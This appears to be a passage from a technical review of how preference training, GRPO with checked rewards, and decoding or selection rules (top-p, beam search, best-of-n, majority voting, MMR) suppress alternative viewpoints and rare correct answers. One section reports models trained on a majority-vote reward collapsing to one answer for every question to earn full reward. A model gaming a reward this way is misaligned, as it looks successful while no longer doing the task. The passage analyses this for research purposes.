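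The multiple-choice results for RLHF are less certain than these percentages make them look. Each setting had only one run, and the measurement uses the probabilities of the answer letters A and B, which many of the trained models had become unlikely to produce. At β = 0.1, the two letters had a combined probability of only 13%. Free-text answers confirm that the default moved further as the penalty weakened, from 4.4 at β = 0.2 to 6.2 at β = 0.001.

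A stronger penalty did not consistently preserve the model's ability to express the other view. In multiple choice, steerability fell faster when the penalty was weak. In free text, it fell from 6.3 to 4.3 with the stronger penalty (β = 0.1) and to 5.4 with the weaker one (β = 0.001), but the loss depended mainly on how long training lasted.

DPO on GPT-4.1 mini separated the two kinds of loss most clearly. At every penalty weight, the model came to favour the trained side almost all the time. But the model trained with β = 2 remained steerable on more than 80% of questions, compared with less than 25% for the one trained with β = 0.05. Users who say nothing about their values would see much the same answers from both models, but those who ask for the other perspective would usually get it only from the β = 2 model.

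### Failure to recognise the other view

A model that doesn't follow an instruction may be unable to recognise the answer it calls for, or may recognise that answer and still give another. In these experiments, when models failed to follow instructions for the untrained side, they usually also failed to recognise that side's answer. On a smaller set of questions, they recognised both sides' answers but still didn't follow the instruction. Dierking and colleagues conclude that such refusal explains only a small share of the loss.

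It is less clear whether the models had stopped understanding the other view. A model that guessed at random would pass the recognition test on about 25% of questions, since it has to be right for both sides. The trained models passed on only 11%, so they must have been systematically choosing the trained side's answer. A model that had learned to do this whatever the question asked would fail both the steering test and the recognition test, even if it still understood the other view. The same models could still argue for the other side in free text, which also suggests that they had not forgotten it.

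The researchers used survey questions from the Pew Research Center's American panel to train models towards the majority answers of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. At least on this dataset, steerability on the political questions fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition of each group's answer rose from 13% to 33%.

The last column of the SFT table shows the results of an attempt to restore recognition directly. The researchers fine-tuned the collapsed Llama-3.1 models on questions about which action matched a given perspective, with correct answers for both sides. Steerability returned to 95%, slightly above its original level, although the training included no instructions to adopt a view. Part of the gain may come from practice on a closely related task, since recognition and steering prompts have similar wording. On the political survey questions, the same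 method raised steerability to 66%, well above the level before any training.

The improvement came after relatively few updates, which suggests that one-sided training had made the other view hard to elicit without erasing it. The improvement also carried over to free text, but some of the repaired models produced many malformed answers, and one gave a valid reply only 21% of the time.

Recognition training did little for users who never ask for another perspective. In ten of the twelve models, the trained side was still the default on at least 92% of questions. Dierking and colleagues propose changing the default through stance-distribution matching, which penalises a model for departing from a chosen mix of views.

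## Training experiments with automatically checked answers

Training on an automatic check leaves equally correct answers in their original ratio at the optimum derived earlier. If correct answers disappear in practice, the cause must be how the model is sampled and updated during training, or the check itself.

### How a rare solution misses its reward

Most of these experiments use GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, say 16, and a program marks each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every answer then gets an advantage,

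Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is its mark and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers above the group average more probable and answers below it less probable. With 4 right answers out of 16, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A single right answer out of 16 gets 3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect. When all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A clipping rule also removes the incentive for further change once an answer's probability has moved by a set fraction, such as 20%, in one batch.

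Suppose the model gives a question's standard solution 30% of the time and an unusual but correct one 1% of the time. The unusual solution is missing from 85% of groups of 16 answers (0.99¹⁶), and the standard one from 0.3%. An average group contains 4.8 copies of the standard solution and 0.16 of the unusual one, so training reinforces the standard solution about thirty times as often. The unusual solution is still missing from 72% of groups when the group size is doubled to 32.

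A solution that is missing from a group can still lose probability. In the simplified model with one logit per answer, its logit stays the same, while the logits of the right answers in the group rise and those of the wrong ones fall by the same total amount. If the wrong answers all make one very common mistake, that mistake loses a lot of probability and the missing solution gains some of it. If they make many different mistakes, each of them rare, those mistakes have little probability to lose, so the growth of the standard solution lowers the probability of all other answers, including the missing one. This also happens with any mix of wrong answers once the standard solution has become the model's main answer.

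Once the model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, 85% of groups contain only correct answers. Most groups then provide no further training on that question, so an unusual solution that has become rare has little chance to recover.

### When the untrained model overtakes

If a model loses all its solutions to some problems, the loss shows up in pass@k. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems with probability 0.1. After training, it might solve six with probability 0.9 and never solve the other four.

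| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 4 | 34% | 60% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants one answer, but the base model is better for someone who can check 64 answers automatically, because it will almost certainly solve all ten problems.

The crossover doesn't show that the trained model can no longer produce the four solutions. If the probability of each had dropped to 1 in 1,000 instead of zero, the model would still score about 62% at k = 64, but over 99% at k = 4,096.

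In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such crossovers in real models. For maths, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on the hardest tests. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and in maths problems with pictures, where training had started from models already tuned to follow instructions.

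They also listed the problems that each model could solve. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the 7B base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

These comparisons used finished models with different training recipes. For a more controlled test, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 maths problems and tested it on 821 similar problems and on MATH500, a different set of 500. In the GRPO run, they tracked the model over 450 steps.

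| Training steps | Similar problems, pass@1 | Similar problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss in coverage came later. At step 150, the model solved only about seven fewer of the 821 problems in 256 attempts than before training, and it solved five more on MATH500. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. By step 450, it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems than before training.

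The paper's claim that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large k across all benchmarks is too strong. In the main comparison, all six training algorithms beat the base model on MATH500 at k = 256. One, Reinforce++, was also slightly ahead on the training problems and the similar test problems. The data support the narrower claim that this kind of training raises accuracy far more than coverage, and that coverage can fall if training continues.

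Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. For two AIME problems, they computed the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, and most were typical of what the base model tends to write. Two problems are a small sample, but the result is consistent with training that makes the base model's more successful kinds of answer more frequent. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to imitate solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its base model across the whole range of k. Imitation had removed most of the variety in the Olmo 3 Think models' answers, so a model's answers can become more uniform while it solves more problems, provided the examples it imitates contain solutions it rarely found before.

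### Lucky guesses and longer training

Lucky guesses can raise pass@k even on tests without multiple-choice options. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the correct one. This could favour base models, whose answers are more varied.

To check whether right answers came from sound reasoning, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning. The base model then had sound solutions for 5 of 6 hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Solutions with some errors could still count as sound. One printed solution reaches the right answer,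 73, only after two failed attempts with arithmetic errors.

This answers the claim that base models only guess, but it doesn't establish their lead on AIME, where a difference of one or two problems could be luck. The programming results are better evidence for the crossover, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

A separate objection is that the training was too short or too narrow. Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia make this case in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer on a wider mix of tasks. They used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model with the current one. They report that the trained model beat its starting point over a wide range of k, including on tasks that the starting model never solved. Lucky guesses would raise the starting model's score, so they can't explain the trained model's lead.

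A model that "never solved" a problem in 256 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 1.2%, so the training may have found a rare solution and made it common. For someone who needs the answer, this is nearly as good as a new ability, and it is the opposite of suppression. Liu and colleagues' result shows that long training need not narrow a model, but they changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change prevented the narrowing. Their result is also consistent with the fall in Yue and colleagues' 450-step run, which used 2,000 problems from one subject and no KL penalty.

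Formal mathematics removes the problem of lucky guesses almost entirely, because a program called a proof assistant checks every step.

### Bias towards proofs that are already likely

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that writes proofs for the proof assistant Lean. They trained it on 9,600 theorems, making one pass through the set with 32 attempts at each theorem, and tested it on 200 others. The trained model did much better than the original when each had between 1 and 16 attempts per theorem. The advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew, and with several hundred the original model was ahead.

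Their explanation starts from an example in which training multiplies the chance of solving a theorem by 1.2. If the chance was one half before training, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but pass@512 was already almost 100% and can barely improve. If the chance was 1 in 512, pass@1 rises by only 0.04 points, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. To improve pass@k at large k, training has to reinforce solutions whose probability is roughly 1/k.

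For 800 of the training theorems, He et al. ranked the proofs in each sampled group by their probability before training, then checked which correct ones had become more probable by the end. The more likely a correct proof was at the start, the more often its probability had risen. The least likely correct proofs almost never became more probable, even though they had been in the sample and the check had accepted them. He et al. call this pattern "rank bias".

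The researchers suspect that the optimiser causes this result. Missing samples can't explain it, and neither can the objective, which gives equally correct proofs the same advantage. Shared weights may contribute, since similar proofs in a group reinforce one another and an unusual proof gets no such reinforcement. The researchers ranked proofs by the probability of the whole text, so some of the lowest-ranked proofs may have been long versions of a common idea.

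When the researchers changed the reward to favour less likely correct proofs and took two optimisation steps per batch instead of one, the bias reversed. The bias is therefore a feature of ordinary GRPO settings, not of checked rewards in general.

Even the ordinary version solved 7,860 of the training theorems within 32 attempts during its single pass, 153 more than the untrained model. DeepSeek had also trained the same starting model with GRPO, and in He and colleagues' tests, the starting model did not overtake that version at any number of attempts up to 128. With 128 attempts, DeepSeek's version solved 87.5% of the held-out theorems, compared with 83.1% for the starting model. On miniF2F, a standard test for provers, it solved 51.2% with the same number of attempts, compared with 49.2%.

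The evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. He and colleagues found that raising its weight from 0.02 to 0.10 stopped the decline in pass@k at large k, but produced no substantial gain over the starting model. Yue and colleagues found that adding a penalty with a weight of 0.001 left accuracy at k = 1 similar but made pass@128 much lower.

Neither test may have used quite the penalty in the textbook formula. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, point out that GRPO programs usually estimate the KL divergence from samples and add the estimate to the loss. The software then ignores the fact that changing the model also changes which samples it draws, so the updates don't minimise the intended reverse KL. For a single token, the average update is

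−Σ π_ref(a) ∇ log π(a),

which is the gradient of forward KL. Since both penalties leave equally rewarded answers in their original ratio at the optimum, this discrepancy alone doesn't explain why correct answers go missing. It does mean that two projects can report the same penalty weight and restrain their models differently.

### Entropy collapse

Developers often check for narrowing by tracking policy entropy, the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. *What Broke & Why*, a practical account of reinforcement learning, reports a typical case in which the entropy of its first search agent (2026) fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring.

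Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a regular relation between entropy H and test score R:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. Since exp(H) is roughly the effective number of next tokens, the formula says that the score rises in a straight line as that number falls towards one. The score can't exceed b − a, which it reaches when entropy is zero. In runs on 11 models without a KL penalty, Cui and colleagues saw 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score within the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training.

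The direction of the change depends on which tokens training rewards. For a small update that changes each token's logit by Δz,

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz),

where the covariance is taken over the model's own probabilities p. Entropy falls when training raises tokens that are already likely or lowers unlikely ones, and rises when it raises rare tokens or lowers common ones. The same formula applies to complete answers. In the earlier example with right answers at 30% and 10% and a wrong one at 60%, entropy rises at first, because the most common answer is losing probability. It falls later, once the leading right answer dominates. In Cui and colleagues' runs, the covariance stayed mostly positive, so entropy kept falling.

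One of their own methods, KL-Cov, avoids the trade-off between entropy and improvement that their formula suggests. It applies a KL penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Once entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high, according to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page of instructions for repeating the work. The average test score of a 32B model was 52.2% with KL-Cov and 45.8% with GRPO. The formula therefore describes ordinary runs but doesn't hold for every method. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports continued improvement without a loss of entropy, and traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages.

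Entropy, like other measures of diversity, may fall simply because the model has stopped making mistakes. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes part of the usual fall to the removal of wrong reasoning. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) reports that most of the fall happens in an early stage, when performance improves rapidly and the model settles on reasoning that works.

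Entropy looks even less reliable as a measure of success when algorithms are compared. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one algorithm drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7B model still solved 71% of MATH500 when it always chose the most probable token. DAPO had the best score on that measure, at 77.2%, but with 64 attempts at each problem it solved 92.6%, while two other algorithms solved 94.0% and 94.8%. Ranking the algorithms by entropy would not have predicted either result.

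Yue and colleagues tested more directly whether low entropy explains the crossover. They raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, for example from 0.6 to 0.9 on one set of competition problems. The trained model then did slightly better at large k, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model. Training had changed which answers were likely, and sampling at a higher temperature couldn't reverse that change.

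Penalising wrong answers may harm variety much less than rewarding right ones. *CoRPO* (2025) cites Zhu and colleagues as finding that training that only penalised wrong answers improved pass@k at every k, whereas training that only rewarded right answers reduced diversity. This fits the group arithmetic above, since penalising a wrong answer frees probability for every other answer, including correct ones the model didn't sample, while rewarding a right answer takes probability from them.

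### When the score is the model's own majority vote

All of these methods need a way to check whether an answer is right. Where no answer key exists, some researchers have the model answer a question several times and treat the most frequent answer as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The score then measures agreement rather than correctness, so a right answer gets 0 if a wrong one is more frequent.

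Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a question: nine are 12, five are 15, and two are 20. The correct answer is 15. Scoring against an answer key would give each correct answer an advantage of 1.48. Scoring by majority vote instead gives each 12 an advantage of 0.88 and every other answer, including the correct ones, −1.13. Training then makes the majority larger, so the next vote is even more likely to choose 12.

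Average accuracy can rise even when training leaves a model unable to solve some questions. If a model is right 60% of the time on each of seven questions and 40% of the time on each of three others, and only ever gives one wrong answer to each question, its average accuracy is 54%. If training then makes it always give its more common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model can no longer solve the other three.

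Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, trained three models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems and compared several rewards. With the voting reward, accuracy often improved early in training and then fell sharply. The number of different final answers fell at the same time, until the model gave the same answer to every question in a batch, and even across batches. This goes further than suppressing the minority answer to each question. If a model answers "7" to every question, its answers always agree, so it earns the full reward without using the question.

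For each unstable model, the researchers chose the version that was most accurate on a validation set, so their main results for voting come from before the collapse. Measuring that accuracy requires the correct answers that voting was supposed to replace. The table compares these versions of Qwen2.5-7B with the same model trained on correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Majority vote | Answer key |
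|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.0% | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| MATH-500 | 49.2% | 71.0% | 75.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.4% | 11.3% | 18.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 1.7% | 4.2% | 11.3% |

Voting was almost as good as the answer key on school problems, where the most common answer is usually right. It produced about half of the answer key's gain on one set of competition problems and about a quarter on the other. This is consistent with voting penalising right answers most often on hard problems, but the study didn't count how often this happened.

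To prevent the collapse, Ye and colleagues exclude the tokens of the final answer from the update, so that training changes only the reasoning before it. They also replace the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to each answer's share of the group. Training remained stable, and the 7B model's scores rose to 14.2% on AIME 2024 and 8.5% on AIME 2025. But the share-based reward still gives common answers higher rewards. In the example with 16 answers, the right answer would get a reward of 0.31, below the group average of 0.43, so training would still make the reasoning behind it less likely.

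## Selection by score when a model generates

The rules that turn a model's probabilities into replies can also suppress valid answers, without further training. They favour replies with high scores, and the score may be the model's own probability, a reward model's rating or the number of matching answers.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

The first selection happens at every token. Top-k sampling, which *Control the Temperature* (2025) traces to Fan and colleagues in 2018, keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p or nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose a model gives five possible next tokens probabilities of 70, 20, 6, 3 and 1%. At p = 0.95, the first two total only 90%, so top-p sampling also keeps the third, which brings the total to 96%, and drops the last two. It then scales up the remaining probabilities to total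 100%.

Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At T = 0.5 it squares them, which makes unlikely words rarer but removes none. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), systems typically apply temperature before top-p. A low temperature therefore makes top-p remove more words.

| Word | Model | T = 0.5 | Top-p 0.95 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
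| A | 70% | 91.7% | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| B | 20% | 7.5% | 20.8% | 7.5% |
| C | 6% | 0.7% | 6.3% | 0 |
| D | 3% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1% | 0.02% | 0 | 0 |

The optimum under a KL penalty leaves every answer some probability, however small, but truncation sets some probabilities to exactly zero. If truncation removes word D, the model will never produce a joke that depends on it, no matter how many times it is asked.

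*Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) credits Holtzman and colleagues (2020) with introducing nucleus sampling, which cuts off the unreliable tail of the distribution to stop generated text from degenerating. Without truncation, if just 1% of the probability at each token fell on nonsense, a 200-token reply would have an 87% chance of containing some.

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran 5,261 human-written texts through five open models to find out what else the cut removes. At each position, they checked whether the rule would have kept the writer's actual next token. The last row of the table shows epsilon sampling, which keeps every token whose probability is above a fixed threshold, here 0.0003.

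| Rule | Model's probability removed | Writers' tokens removed | Average tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18% | 18.8% | 10 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8% | 8.1% | 50 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8% | 8.8% | 86 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4% | 4.7% | 211 |
| Epsilon | 4% | 4.2% | 91 |

The second and third columns nearly match, so on average writers used the tail about as often as the models' probabilities suggest. They would have used it much less often if it held only the models' mistakes. Garcés Arias and colleagues present epsilon sampling as a large improvement on top-p at 0.9. Most of that improvement comes from removing less probability, since top-p at 0.95 does nearly as well. The advantage of epsilon sampling is that it achieves this result with fewer than half as many tokens.

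These rates are hard to translate into lost answers. If removals were independent, only about 9% of 50-token passages would get through top-p at 0.95 with no tokens removed, but removals tend to cluster. A writer who can't use one word can also often make the same point with another. The five models are also fairly old and have at most 11 billion parameters.

Beam search looks for the most probable complete text. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by a token and discards all but the most probable results. This can suppress even a majority answer, because the search compares individual wordings and an answer's probability may be split among many of them. Suppose a model recommends coffee 60% of the time, in thirty equally likely wordings, and tea 40% of the time, in ten equally likely wordings. Each coffee reply has a probability of 2% and each tea reply 4%, so a search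 that finds the most probable text will always recommend tea.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n selects among complete answers, usually by a reward model's score. If no two answers have the same score, answer y comes out with probability

πₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. Here F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The best of n draws is y exactly when no draw beats y and at least one draw is y.

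An answer from the lower half of the score range can reach the user only if all n draws come from that half, which has a 6% chance at n = 4 and a 0.0015% chance at n = 16. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a narrow lead counts as much as a wide one. If a model answers coffee 60% of the time and tea 40%, and coffee always scores slightly higher, tea's share falls to 2.6% at n = 4 and to about one in 2.3 million at n = 16. RLHF at β = 1 would barely change the shares for a reward gap that small. But real scores also vary with wording, so a well-written tea reply may beat a clumsy coffee one, making tea's share higher than these figures.

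Rare answers appear much more often under best-of-n if they score highly. An answer with a probability of 1% and the highest possible score appears 15% of the time at n = 16. Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n.

Researchers often describe how far best-of-n moves a model from its reference with the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 0.64 at n = 4 and 1.84 at n = 16. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n becomes. The bound is close to exact when every individual answer is so unlikely that the same one almost never comes up twice, as with long texts. So the same procedure can move a model by about 1.8 when one counts texts and by 0.69 when one counts the two drinks they recommend.

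In the two-answer case, the probability of the lower-scoring answer falls from 50% to 0.0015% at n = 16, while the KL divergence stays below 0.7. A low KL divergence is therefore no evidence that selection has preserved valid answers.

Increasing n suppresses low-scoring replies faster than it improves quality. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-n reply scores higher than an ordinary one at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Going from n = 16 to n = 64 raises this maximum from 94% to 98%, while the chance of getting a reply from the lower-scoring half falls from one in 65,536 to one in 2 × 10¹⁹.

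### When more samples make the choice worse

An imperfect scorer adds another problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the quality that best-of-n loses compared with an ideal policy. Leaving out constant factors, and for large enough n, the loss is at most

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε)/n + √(n ε²),

where R_max is the highest possible reward and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the model's own answers. C measures coverage, meaning how well the model's samples cover the answers that the ideal policy would give. If the ideal policy gives only correct answers, in the model's own proportions, C is 1 divided by their share. When 1% of samples are correct, C is 100.

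The first term falls as n grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the samples. The second rises, because a larger sample contains more answers that the scorer overrates. A rare correct answer is unlikely to appear unless n is large, but a large n also gives overrated answers more chances to be selected.

Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 answers per question from the small model Phi-3-Mini. On GSM8K, choosing by the weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with ordinary sampling, while choosing by the two largest raised it by 12% and 13%. With the weakest reward model, accuracy rose at first and then fell as the number of answers increased. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) reports a similar problem, in which large samples introduced unusual wrong answers that the reward model sometimes scored above correct ones.

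A formula in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) helps explain why this hurts rare answers most. Suppose a scorer accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the system returns one of the accepted answers at random. If half the model's answers are right, the returned answer is right 90% of the time. If 5% are right, it is right only 32% of the time, and if 1% are right, 8%. Drawing more samples makes up for right answers that the scorer rejects, but not for wrong ones it accepts.

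Huang and colleagues also propose an algorithm that stops the decline. It aims to return each answer with probability

π_ref(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the weak scorer, accuracy on GSM8K was 0.9% above ordinary sampling instead of 5.6% below it. The method protects against overrated answers, not underrated ones, since the target gives any answer that scores below λ a probability of exactly zero.

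### Majority voting

When answers are short enough to compare, a system can return the most frequent one instead of using a reward model. Suppose 35% of a model's samples give the right answer, 45% share one wrong answer and the rest scatter over many others. Among 16 samples, at least one is right 99.9% of the time, but the right answer wins the vote outright only 28% of the time. The common wrong answer wins 62% of the time, and the two tie in the rest. With 101 samples, the right answer wins only about 12% of the time. As the number of samples grows, the chance that at least one is right (pass@k) can only rise, but the vote becomes more likely to return the model's most probable answer.

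Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how often selection methods fail to pick a correct answer that the model has generated. They sampled 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. To choose one answer per problem, they tried a majority vote, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the best success rate among these methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

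Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which are worth little. To check, the researchers read 105 solutions that reached the right answer on the easier GSM8K problems, and found sound reasoning in more than 90%. On problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, one was not, and the other three belonged to a problem with an error in the answer key. This suggests that selectors do discard properly reasoned answers, though nobody ran this check on MATH, where the gap was widest.

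Average accuracy can hide how often voting hurts. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 answers per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a 64-sample vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |

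The average rises although accuracy falls on most questions, because voting pushes the accuracy on each question towards 0 or 100%, and the gains are larger than the losses. If the right answer has a 30% share of the answers, voting lowers accuracy on that question by up to 30 points when another answer is more common, and raises it by up to 70 when the right answer is the most common. Both models were close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the right answers that the vote discarded may have been guesses.

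The minority samples look no less certain than the others. In a further run with Qwen, Bahuguna compared the probability of the chosen option letter with that of the next-best letter. The median gap was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of about 700 million to one, in samples that disagreed with the most common answer. Within a question, the gap did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a system couldn't use it to decide when to trust a minority sample.

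A wrong answer can win a vote by a large margin simply because the model tends to give it. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulated votes in which the model had a fixed tendency to give some wrong answers to each question more often than others, and the samples were otherwise independent. This reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement observed when the vote was wrong for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, and almost all of it for five open models. Drawing more samples from the same model only measures this tendency more precisely.

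### Recovering a correct minority

A scorer can in principle pick out a right answer that appears only once among a model's samples. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *The Majority is not always right* that whether a scorer does better than a majority vote depends on the scorer and the model. They drew eight solutions to each AIME and HMMT competition problem from Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode on or off, and applied different methods of selecting among them.

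| | AIME 2025, reasoning on | HMMT 2025, reasoning on | AIME 2025, reasoning off | HMMT 2025, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 35.7% | 22.8% | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| Majority vote | 45.9% | 26.7% | 15.4% | 7.3% |
| Best of 8, 72B reward model | 40.4% | 22.0% | 18.6% | 9.0% |
| Trained aggregator | 50.0% | 32.1% | 19.8% | 12.8% |
| At least one of 8 correct | 61.4% | 44.3% | 24.5% | 14.1% |

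With reasoning on, the vote did better than the reward model but still discarded the correct answer in roughly 16% of cases on AIME and 18% on HMMT. With reasoning off, correct answers were scarcer and the reward model did better than the vote. Weighting the vote by the reward model's scores did not solve the problem, and with reasoning on it did worse than a plain vote on both tests. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that weighted voting can keep failing however many samples one draws, even with an exact reward. If a wrong answer is common enough, its many small weights add up to more than the few large weights of the correct answer.

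The aggregator is a language model that reads all eight solutions and writes its own. Zhao and colleagues trained it on every problem set where the majority was wrong, plus half as many where it was right. It can correct errors as well as choose between solutions, so its lead may not come only from recovering minority answers. But its lead was largest when the biggest group of matching answers was small, which is when the correct answer is most likely to be in the minority.

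Other results depend heavily on which questions researchers count. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports separately on cases where the majority is wrong and a minority is right. Voting scores 0% on these by definition, while an auditing method recovered 65% of them on GSM8K and 82% on AMC, a maths competition. When the majority was right, the method kept the right answer 97% of the time on GSM8K and 92% on AMC. Gains over all questions tend to be much smaller. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) gave more weight to confident groups of samples with similar reasoning, and beat a plain vote by 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A selector can therefore recover many minority answers without changing the overall score much, provided the majority is usually right.

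### Ranking without duplicates

Some systems return a list, or use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for documents and puts the best matches into the model's prompt. A ranker usually scores each document separately for relevance, so two copies of the same news story get almost the same score. If one ranks first, the other is likely to rank second, and an equally useful document with a different view may be left out.

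Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in 1998, builds the list one item at a time. At each step it picks the document i with the highest value of

w · rᵢ − (1 − w) · max sim(i, j),

where rᵢ is the document's relevance, the maximum runs over the documents j already on the list, and w sets the balance between relevance and novelty. Suppose story A has a relevance of 0.90 and its near-copy 0.89, with a similarity of 0.95 between them. Story B offers another view, with a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.30 to either copy. Story C is barely on topic, with a relevance of 0.50 and a similarity of 0.05 to everything else.

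| w | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Copy of A | B | C |
| 0.7 | A | B | Copy of A | C |
| 0.5 | A | B | C | Copy of A |

At 0.7, the other view moves up to second place. At 0.5, even the barely relevant story ranks above the copy. That is harmless here, but in a narrow collection, where good documents resemble one another, the same rule can displace useful ones.

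Evidence on whether MMR helps is mixed. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes a system in which MMR made the final answers more accurate. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that MMR consistently lowered NDCG@10 in specialised collections. NDCG@10 is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results, and its standard form gives full credit to a second copy of a document. Replacing a relevant duplicate with something slightly less relevant therefore lowers the score, even if the replacement would lead to a better answer.

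Language models now often do the ranking. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) gave several of them the same documents and compared their choices with those of MMR and BM25, a standard keyword ranker. When choosing three documents, a GPT model picked ones that were more similar in meaning than those either baseline picked. A Llama model's choices were about as varied as the baselines', and when it chose five documents, they were more varied than BM25's. So not all rankers based on language models favour redundant documents. The paper compared only the chosen documents, so it doesn't show whether the GPT model's selections led to narrower answers.

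### Selection on top of training

Brown and colleagues compared three selection rules on the same 10,000 answers per problem, whereas in a training experiment the data, the optimiser and the shared weights all change the model together. An answer lost to a selection rule is also easy to recover, because the model still gives it when the system drops the rule.

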